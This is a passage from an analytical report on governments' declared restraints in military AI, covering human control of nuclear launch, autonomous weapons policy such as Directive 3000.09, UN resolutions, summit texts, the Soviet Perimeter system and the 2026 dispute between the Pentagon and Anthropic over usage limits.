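Pakistan gave its reasons in a reply printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General that collects the views of 31 governments. It argued that deterrence relies on human rationality, perception and political decisions, and that removing people from the process makes accidental escalation more likely. It also feared that AI-based surveillance could give a state false confidence that it could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Pakistan probably had India in mind. It wanted the Conference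 on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to work out a shared commitment to human control. The conference decides by consensus and has concluded no treaty since the 1990s, so a state that waits for it to act accepts no limits in the meantime.

In its reply in the same collection, India called human judgment and oversight essential in military AI but did not mention nuclear weapons. Misri addressed them ten months later. Such omissions are poor evidence of a change of policy. France also left nuclear weapons out of its April 2025 reply, despite its 2022 promise, and it cited that promise again in its national report for the 2026 review conference.

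China first supported the principle in November 2024, jointly with the United States. A year later, it wrote more generally in its own white paper that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that the relevant weapons must stay under human control.

In its 2025 reply, which did not mention nuclear weapons, Russia accepted that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change what an AI weapon is doing or switch it off. But it insisted that each state should choose its own form of control, which could include "means other than direct control", such as limits on the types of target or on how long a weapon operates.

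In its report to the 2026 review conference, Russia finally did so, adding that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the Arms Control Association's director, quotes the report as calling this approach "an immutable constant". Yet in a position paper the following month, Russia still referred readers to its 2025 reply for its principles on military AI (Russian Federation, 2026). Russia seems to regard its statement on nuclear weapons as part of its nuclear policy more than its AI policy.

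France and the United States made the promise less than two months after the British strategy. Pakistan made it 27 months after the strategy, if its endorsement of the Seoul text counts. China made it after 29 months, India after 44 and Russia after 47.

Russia and China never joined the American pledge on satellite tests, but their position on human control of nuclear weapons resembles the Western one, probably in part because they could word it themselves. In its 2025 reply, Russia dismissed summits on "responsible" military AI, organised by Western states, as divisive and no basis for common work. In a national report to the NPT conference, it could support human control without endorsing those summits. The position also required little change, since Moscow had kept people in charge of launch decisions during the Cold War for its own reasons.

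Dean's appeal may have helped, but this cannot be established from the dates. China agreed to a joint sentence six months later, after talks between the two governments. Russia made its statement two years after the appeal, in a report for a conference that was already scheduled. By then the General Assembly had also adopted resolution 80/23, in December 2025, urging nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies on human control of their command systems. India made its statement two months after the resolution and Russia five months after it, although Russia had voted against it.

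### After the change of government in Washington

The Biden administration's strongest promise to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions was an order to its own officials. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum on AI in national security, and a National Security Council committee issued a framework of rules with it. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024) explains that agencies could request yearly waivers from the safeguards on high-impact uses of AI, but not from the list of prohibited uses. That list included removing the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The framework did allow intelligence reports based solely on AI output, if readers were given enough warning.

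An order like this gives a pledge more force inside a government than a strategy paper does, because an official who ignores the order is disobeying an instruction. The order gives other states no additional rights, and a new president can withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

Less than two weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's main executive order on AI, a separate document from October 2023, and Trump did so on his first day in office. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by his administration on human control of nuclear weapons until May 2026, although Congress had written a version of the principle into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The United States voted against resolution 80/23 during this period. At the start of 2026, a foreign analyst could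 reasonably have wondered whether the promise still stood.

The new administration renewed the 2022 pledge in slightly different words. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This replaced the 2022 wording, which covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The United States told the review conference that it had also held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

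Kimball says that diplomacy to promote these principles has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous weapons faster. Diplomacy to promote the moratorium on satellite tests has stalled in much the same way.

Analysts disagree about how fast AI is entering American nuclear operations. Kimball believes that the United States and its rivals are integrating it rapidly. He cites the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though they mention AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. They and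 Kimball could both be right, because a command can use AI heavily to sort data without involving it in launch decisions. The commander also had a budgetary reason to present the command as modern. Neither account describes anything that would clearly break the promise.

Britain has also changed government since the Conservatives published the strategy containing its pledge in 2022. Labour took office in July 2024. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a reply to a question about safeguards on AI in the submarine deterrent, Pollard repeated the promise almost word for word, but referred to "any potential application" of AI in strategic systems where the strategy had referred to any use.

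The promise has therefore survived a change of ruling party in two countries. That is mildly reassuring about the next change, but neither incoming government had an obvious reason to want automated launch, so the record doesn't show what would happen if one did.

### Israel and North Korea

In its April 2025 reply to the Secretary-General, Israel supported keeping military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control" and noted that it had endorsed the American-led declaration on military AI. The United States had already removed the pledge on nuclear weapons from that declaration, and Israel did not mention nuclear weapons in its reply.

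Israel could hardly make a statement about "our nuclear weapons", as Britain did, without ending its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has any. It could support a general principle, as Pakistan did, without mentioning its own arsenal. Israel's silence on nuclear matters long predates AI, so it is not evidence of how Israel would make a launch decision.

North Korea did not reply to the UN by the deadline, and it has no entry in the Arms Control Association's inventory. The United States did not reply by the deadline either, but it had stated its position elsewhere. In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces under which a strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the weapons or officers would do so under orders given in advance.

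Either arrangement would let North Korea warn an enemy that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. A promise that a person will always decide could weaken that warning, so a North Korean pledge would be more informative than most of the statements in the table.

### Pressure from other states

Governments without nuclear weapons have asked for more than nuclear-armed states have pledged. Indonesia and Germany both raised the issue in replies to the UN Secretary-General. Indonesia said that nuclear-armed states must keep meaningful human control over their weapons and delivery systems until they abolish them. Germany, which relies on American nuclear protection, warned of serious consequences for stability if AI entered nuclear command. The Secretary-General urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that "any decision on nuclear use be made by humans, not machines". So far they have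 published separate statements, and the five recognised nuclear powers have no common text.

The NPT review conference in the spring of 2026 might have produced one, but it ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Kimball blames the five nuclear powers, which he says methodically removed any passage that would have committed them to start disarmament negotiations or even to hold urgent discussions. The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, called the failure "not surprising" (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). The failure did not affect the Russian and American promises, because each government had made its own in a national report that nobody else had to approve. The three-power promise of 2022 had also survived a failed conference.

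According to the Associated Press's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty also attended, as did 46 observers.

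All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The parties to the ban treaty have no nuclear weapons to offer in exchange for a pledge, and they asked for something that seven of the nine already support in general terms. Their appeal would matter most if it persuaded Israel or North Korea, or led the other seven to make a more precise commitment. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite the boycott. She cited a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French decision to widen compensation for test victims, but neither concerns how a government would decide to launch nuclear weapons.

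## What states have declared about autonomous weapons and other uses of AI

Few governments seem to want a machine that can launch nuclear missiles by itself, but many want a drone that can still find and hit a tank after jamming has cut its link to the operator. In the earlier model, this means that g, the gain from the forbidden act, is much larger for autonomous weapons than for automated nuclear launch. A rival would therefore learn more from a firm promise to give up autonomous weapons, but governments have worded their promises so that they give up very little.

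### China, Britain and France

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation to UN talks in Geneva said it was willing to negotiate a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. China said the ban would cover use but not development. On the same day the Chinese air force announced a contest for swarms of autonomous drones.

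China's offer depended on a treaty that other states would also have to accept, so it was not a unilateral pledge. No such treaty exists, so China has promised nothing about its own forces. China also defined the weapons so narrowly that the definition would cover hardly any system a military would want to buy. A ban on use alone would also be hard to verify. A drone that an operator steers and one that picks its own target can be the same aircraft with different software, so wreckage may not show which it was.

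China has kept to this position in its later papers. In December 2021 it urged the major powers not to seek absolute military superiority through AI. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which people can always control. China did not say in either paper that it would stop building anything.

The British government has said for years that it does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved that term for machines able to understand higher-level intent, or roughly what a commander is trying to achieve. No such machine existed, so the pledge did not rule out any weapon that British forces could have bought. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments. A policy paper accompanying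 the 2022 defence AI strategy described weapons closer to those that exist. It rejected systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but the government decides what involvement is appropriate.

President Emmanuel Macron of France said in 2018 that he was "dead against" letting machines decide to kill. A year later his defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous weapons but said it could develop partially autonomous ones, as long as commanders kept control of them.

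Like Lithuania's pledge on satellite tests, these promises are believable because they give up almost nothing. Britain and France have renounced weapons that their own officers cannot direct or recall, and an army has little use for such weapons. Both countries may still field a drone that chooses its targets within an area and period set by an officer.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has not promised even that much. Its policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first version from November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports have often described the directive as a ban. The Service also reports that senior officials have said the country may be compelled to develop these weapons if its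 competitors do.

The directive requires designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test the weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for more input. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the Pentagon must test it again. If a weapon needs senior review, three top officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before the forces field it.

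The US government explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of human judgment could differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Judgment also does not require manual control. For example, an officer might judge that only enemy radars operate along a stretch of coast, then send a drone to attack radars there for an hour and let it choose among them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or autonomous cyber capabilities.

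The United States opposes a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. In another 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. This argument is reasonable if a weapon works as well in war as it did in testing, but it is weaker when an enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

Congress learns more about how the Pentagon applies the directive than foreign military planners do, who mostly have to take the Pentagon's word that it holds the required reviews. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain it. He must also report waivers and, until the end of 2029, submit a yearly account of the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

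On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews may keep the rules in step with the technology, but they also mean that foreign governments can rely on the directive's wording for only about a year.

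A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a hurried rewrite could remove the requirements that weapons function as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow an operator to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He also worried that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon so that it killed friendly troops or local civilians, in the hope that the allied host country would restrict American bases or overflights. If he is right, keeping the safeguards is in the United States' own interest whatever its rivals do.

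The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the main requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defense bill that the committee finished on 10 June would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would specify some of what that means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The bill would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

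The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use more of these systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A person can fly an unmanned drone remotely, so these capabilities need not be autonomous, but a force that buys drones in very large numbers will find it difficult to supply an operator for each one.

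### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain in The Hague. American diplomats used the summit to launch the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which drew on some of the directive's ideas. The first version contained 12 proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. One was that states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The United States revised the declaration that November and removed the promise about nuclear weapons.

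The declaration asks governments to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them and put senior officials in charge of the most consequential systems. A state that did all of this could still field any weapon it chose.

The summit produced a broader text of its own, and two more summits followed.

| Text | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states, including China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
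| US-led Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, including France, Israel and the United Kingdom | China, India, Pakistan and Russia |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 of some 100 countries present, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | China; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present, including France and the United Kingdom | China and the United States |

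China signed only the call to action, the vaguest of the four texts. It committed states to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, but according to the Washington Examiner it also warned that armed forces slow to adopt AI might fall behind their rivals. The Seoul text was more specific, particularly on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* treated China's refusal to sign it as a refusal to keep machines away from nuclear launch. Two months later, however, Xi accepted very similar wording in Lima. His government may have objected more to endorsing a text from a Western-led summit than to the principle itself, as it probably did with the satellite pledge.

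The United States did not sign the text at A Coruña, seemingly for a similar reason. The text affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for testing and clear chains of command, all of which the Pentagon's directive already required. The Trump administration had by then turned against international rules on AI in general. It would be a mistake to treat the missing signature as evidence about American weapons, or the earlier signatures as evidence of restraint.

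### Votes in New York, talks in Geneva

The United States made the same shift in its votes at the UN General Assembly, which has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. It voted for the earlier resolutions, but in 2025 it joined Russia in opposing one that asked the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations. Each resolution is voted on first in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee approved the 2024 text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the 2025 committee vote at 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the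 record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The United States also reversed its vote that year on a separate, milder resolution about military AI, which scheduled three days of discussion. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in voting against. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

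A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, apparently in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total does not show how the United States, Russia or China voted, but American and Russian views were clearer in Geneva that autumn.

At the Geneva talks on 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on the basis of the draft grew from 42 states a year earlier to more than 70. In November, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening those negotiations. About 100 states supported further work, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures,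 according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, the Associated Press reported.

Most states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have not promised to forgo them in the meantime, and calling for a ban commits a government to very little until the ban exists. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that have called for one. Few of them could build an advanced autonomous weapon soon.

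### The American list of prohibited uses

The framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum of October 2024, an internal American document, contained the most detailed list of AI uses that any major power has ruled out. It forbade agencies to use AI to remove people from nuclear decisions, to track individuals solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred AI from making the final decision on someone's immigration status. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it.

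Several of these prohibitions either allowed exceptions or covered only conduct that was already illegal. Liang reported that the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the policy imposed "few substantive safeguards" on a wide range of activities and let agencies decide for themselves how to reduce the risks. Its lawyer Patrick Toomey also objected to the lack of independent oversight. Even so, the list named particular acts, so an official could tell whether a project fell under it.

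The list lasted less than 20 months. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed. The new memorandum rules out using AI for censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds nothing to existing law, because it still allows any surveillance that Congress or the courts permit. Trump also ordered a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain new prohibitions.

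The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. One month after telling the NPT conference that a human would stay in the loop in all cases, the administration therefore appears to have cancelled the order that enforced this promise within the government. The promise still stands, as does the version of the principle that Congress wrote into law. The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But an analyst who had treated Biden's order as the promise's main support would have to consider the promise less reliable, even though its public wording had just become slightly stronger.

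The Pentagon has also resisted a supplier's limits on how it uses AI. In January 2026 it decided that companies must allow it "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against it. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system on which their personnel depend. A government may object to a supplier's veto without planning to do what the supplier forbids, but a rival would still find it hard to believe a later American pledge on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without strong backing.

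### Surveillance, social scoring and superintelligence

Outside the armed forces, states came closest to jointly renouncing uses of AI in November 2021, when the 193 members of the UN agency UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. China, which runs very large facial-recognition systems, was among the states that adopted it. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation has no legal force and does not define mass surveillance.

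The European Union has gone further and passed a law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and public authorities, and has allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places only in listed cases. These bans are backed by courts and fines, unlike any pledge in this field. But the act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a rival can learn nothing from it about how European armies or intelligence services use AI.

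No state has renounced building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, and no nuclear-armed state has promised to stop at a particular level of capability below that. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged at Bletchley Park in England that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but none of them promised not to build it. In the June memorandum, the United States instead promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 concern the companies' own conduct and do not limit what the US government may build or order, so they are not state pledges.

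### Which acts states give up

States have renounced three kinds of act in some form, counting the nuclear statements. There are at least five other kinds, all important to a rival, that no state appears to have renounced.

| Kind of act | Who has renounced it |
|---|---|
| Letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, in varying words |
| Fielding lethal weapons that no person controls | Britain and France; China only as part of a treaty |
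| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's members, without legal force; the EU by law for social scoring, outside national security |
| Developing weapons that choose targets within limits set by a commander | None |
| Using AI to recommend targets to commanders | None |
| Using AI to filter warnings of a nuclear attack | None |
| Using AI to carry out cyberattacks | None |
| Training ever more capable AI models, up to superintelligence | None |

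In the two military cases, governments have promised to keep a person in charge of a decision, but they remain free to build a machine that could make it. Nixon could give up biological weapons entirely, including stockpiles and offensive research, because his advisers saw little use for them, whereas no major power sees little use for AI.

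## Deciding whether to declare restraint or stay ambiguous

No state has promised to keep AI from filtering its warnings of nuclear attack, and few have explained why. Some of that silence is probably inertia, and some is strategic ambiguity. A government can also declare restraint on one issue and stay ambiguous on a related one. For example, seven nuclear powers support human control of nuclear decisions but have published almost nothing about the software that advises the people who make them.

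### The case for ambiguity

In 2008 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled a weak state that may have built a dangerous weapon and can refuse inspections. A stronger rival can't rule out that the weapon exists, so the weak state gets some of the weapon's protection without building it. If the weak state had to reveal that it had no weapon, it might decide to build one. By the same logic, a government could benefit if rivals suspected that its missiles would launch automatically, and a pledge of human control would remove that benefit.

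Iraq's experience shows how badly ambiguity can go when a leader cannot choose which rival will notice it. Saddam Hussein gave up his chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American reaction. Iran did not attack, though it may never have intended to, and the United States invaded in 2003.

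Another argument for silence is that nobody yet knows what the technology will be good for. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil addresses this problem in *The Opacity Trap*, a 2026 article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. *Controlling Tomorrow*, his working paper on the same question, combines original data on agreements since 1850 that restricted a technology early with studies of weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea. He finds that secrecy discourages early restraint because a state cannot see how far its rivals have got. Early control appeals only to an unusually far-sighted state that has reason to think its lead will be short.

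Both of Canfil's cases ended in treaties. A 1971 treaty keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed, and a 1977 treaty bans hostile changes to the weather and the wider environment. By 1977, the United States had already spent years seeding clouds over Laos to flood North Vietnamese supply routes. If Canfil is right, the United States is unlikely to restrain itself on AI soon, because it seeks an "enduring" advantage, as stated in its June 2026 memorandum. But his data concern agreements. A state can withdraw a unilateral pledge more easily than it can leave a treaty, so uncertainty about the future should discourage pledges less than treaties.

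Perry World House accepts that governments want to keep their options open but thinks people overstate this obstacle. It argues that reducing risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that they do so slowly enough that an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A government that waits for the technology to settle may find that companies have already made the important choices.

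The most common objection in Washington is that a pledge would bind only the honest side. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research institute, argues that arms control on AI would be a disastrous mistake because China is building up its forces for political aims that fundamentally conflict with American ones. The best example supporting the objection is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew in secret after Nixon renounced such weapons. Treaties often don't solve this problem either. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate are under no oversight.

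The risk that a rival will cheat is a strong objection to giving up something the state needs, but it has little force against announcing a restraint that the state would practise whatever its rival did. Nixon considered the weapons he renounced useless, so Soviet cheating did not make him worse off for having renounced them.

### The case for declaring

Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the opposite danger in 1978. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. If they cannot tell what the state is building, they have to plan for the worst. Saltini applies this to nuclear command and fears that the five recognised nuclear powers will adopt AI systems before anyone has shown them to be reliable, because each power is afraid of falling behind the others.

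In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence forecast that Moscow could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was four. By then the United States had committed to a large missile programme of its own. Khrushchev's ambiguity therefore did him serious harm, but photographs ended the scare, and few Americans would have believed him if he had announced that he had only four launchers.

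A declaration can also help establish a norm, a shared expectation that other states can appeal to. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that a norm seldom spreads by itself until about a third of states have adopted it. The pledge on anti-satellite tests stopped at 38 states, roughly a fifth of the UN's members.

India's moratorium on nuclear tests is a more encouraging example. India announced it unilaterally in 1998 and reaffirmed it in 2008, when it wanted the countries that export nuclear technology to lift their restrictions on sales. They did, and several made clear that another test would put the arrangement at risk, a consequence that breaking the pledge did not carry in 1998.

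India does not favour every moratorium, however. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate objected to moratoria on producing material for nuclear bombs because they are "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", then restated India's own voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. The two positions can be reconciled because seismometers around the world would detect an Indian test, whereas a rival could make plutonium in a plant that no inspector visits. India also has its own reasons to want more plutonium, so its objection was partly self-interested.

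### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the early 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system that the leadership would switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

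Hoffman found that Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a fully automatic version with no officers involved. The retired Soviet officials whom Hines interviewed gave conflicting accounts of whether such a system had ever entered service.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter the United States. But it may still have steadied Soviet leaders. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, argued that a leader sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service. Russia has not published how it works now or how much of it is automatic.

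This partial knowledge has created some pressure to automate in response. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, cited the Russian system in arguing that the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand". The US government did not adopt the idea. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the same year that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Later American promises of human control are consistent with his view.

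The uncertainty has also made threats easier to issue and harder to interpret. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia, citing statements by Medvedev that he called provocative. The "Dead Hand" was only one part of the quarrel, and the order may have been mostly for show. Still, the exchange gave Russia no visible advantage.

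Evidence that doubt about Perimeter has deterred anyone is hard to find. Enough of Russia's submarines and mobile missiles would probably survive a first strike to retaliate, so Perimeter adds fairly little to what an attacker already has to fear. A state with a small arsenal and a single leader, such as North Korea, has more to gain from the same kind of doubt. Russia's statement in May 2026 that people play a decisive role in its nuclear forces did not remove the doubt, because it is also consistent with Perimeter leaving the launch decision to officers in a bunker.

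### Supporting human control but not the UN resolution

Mexico drafted General Assembly resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command and tried to make it easy to accept. Its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the text created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Arms Control Association reports that the committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. When the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

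RSIS summarises the nuclear powers' reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China reasoned similarly. Pakistan complained that the text did not address nuclear risks from AI outside command systems or differences in how much nuclear states disclose.

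India told the committee on 3 November that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained because states do not yet agree on the concepts involved, because AI might improve nuclear command, and because it did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. India made this statement four weeks before the Assembly adopted the resolution and three months before India's foreign secretary made the promise in Geneva. The adoption therefore cannot have prompted India's position, though Mexico's draft may have prompted India to state it. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the Geneva statement and the resolution both express the conviction that human judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

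The Western complaint about benefits has some basis. The Assembly mentioned that AI might help verify disarmament but not that it might make warning systems more accurate. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also wanted the text to include more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

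But following the resolution would also have required the nuclear powers to give up some of their ambiguity. The UN General Assembly urged them to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and, where national security allowed, to tell other states how they put those policies into practice. Most of them had already affirmed human control. To explain publicly how they maintain it, they would have had to describe which tasks they give to machines and what the officers on duty must check. Even a voluntary request makes later silence more conspicuous. The votes are therefore weak evidence that any of these governments wants automated launch, and somewhat stronger evidence that they want to keep the details to themselves.

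Accepting Russia's argument would postpone the question until the nuclear powers discuss it with each other, which they are not doing now. The Assembly placed the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, but no successor resolution appears to have passed by early December. Under a companion resolution, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for an informal exchange on military AI as a whole, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

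### What the Pentagon would not write down

The same issue arose within the United States in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons and allow any lawful use instead.

On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said publicly that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want to use it to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He gave Anthropic until the following afternoon to accept the new terms and said that no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions.

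Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, told CBS News that it had offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing. He said it would not go further because it had to prepare for what China might do, and that at some point people had to trust the military to do the right thing. Anthropic replied that the language it had received would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

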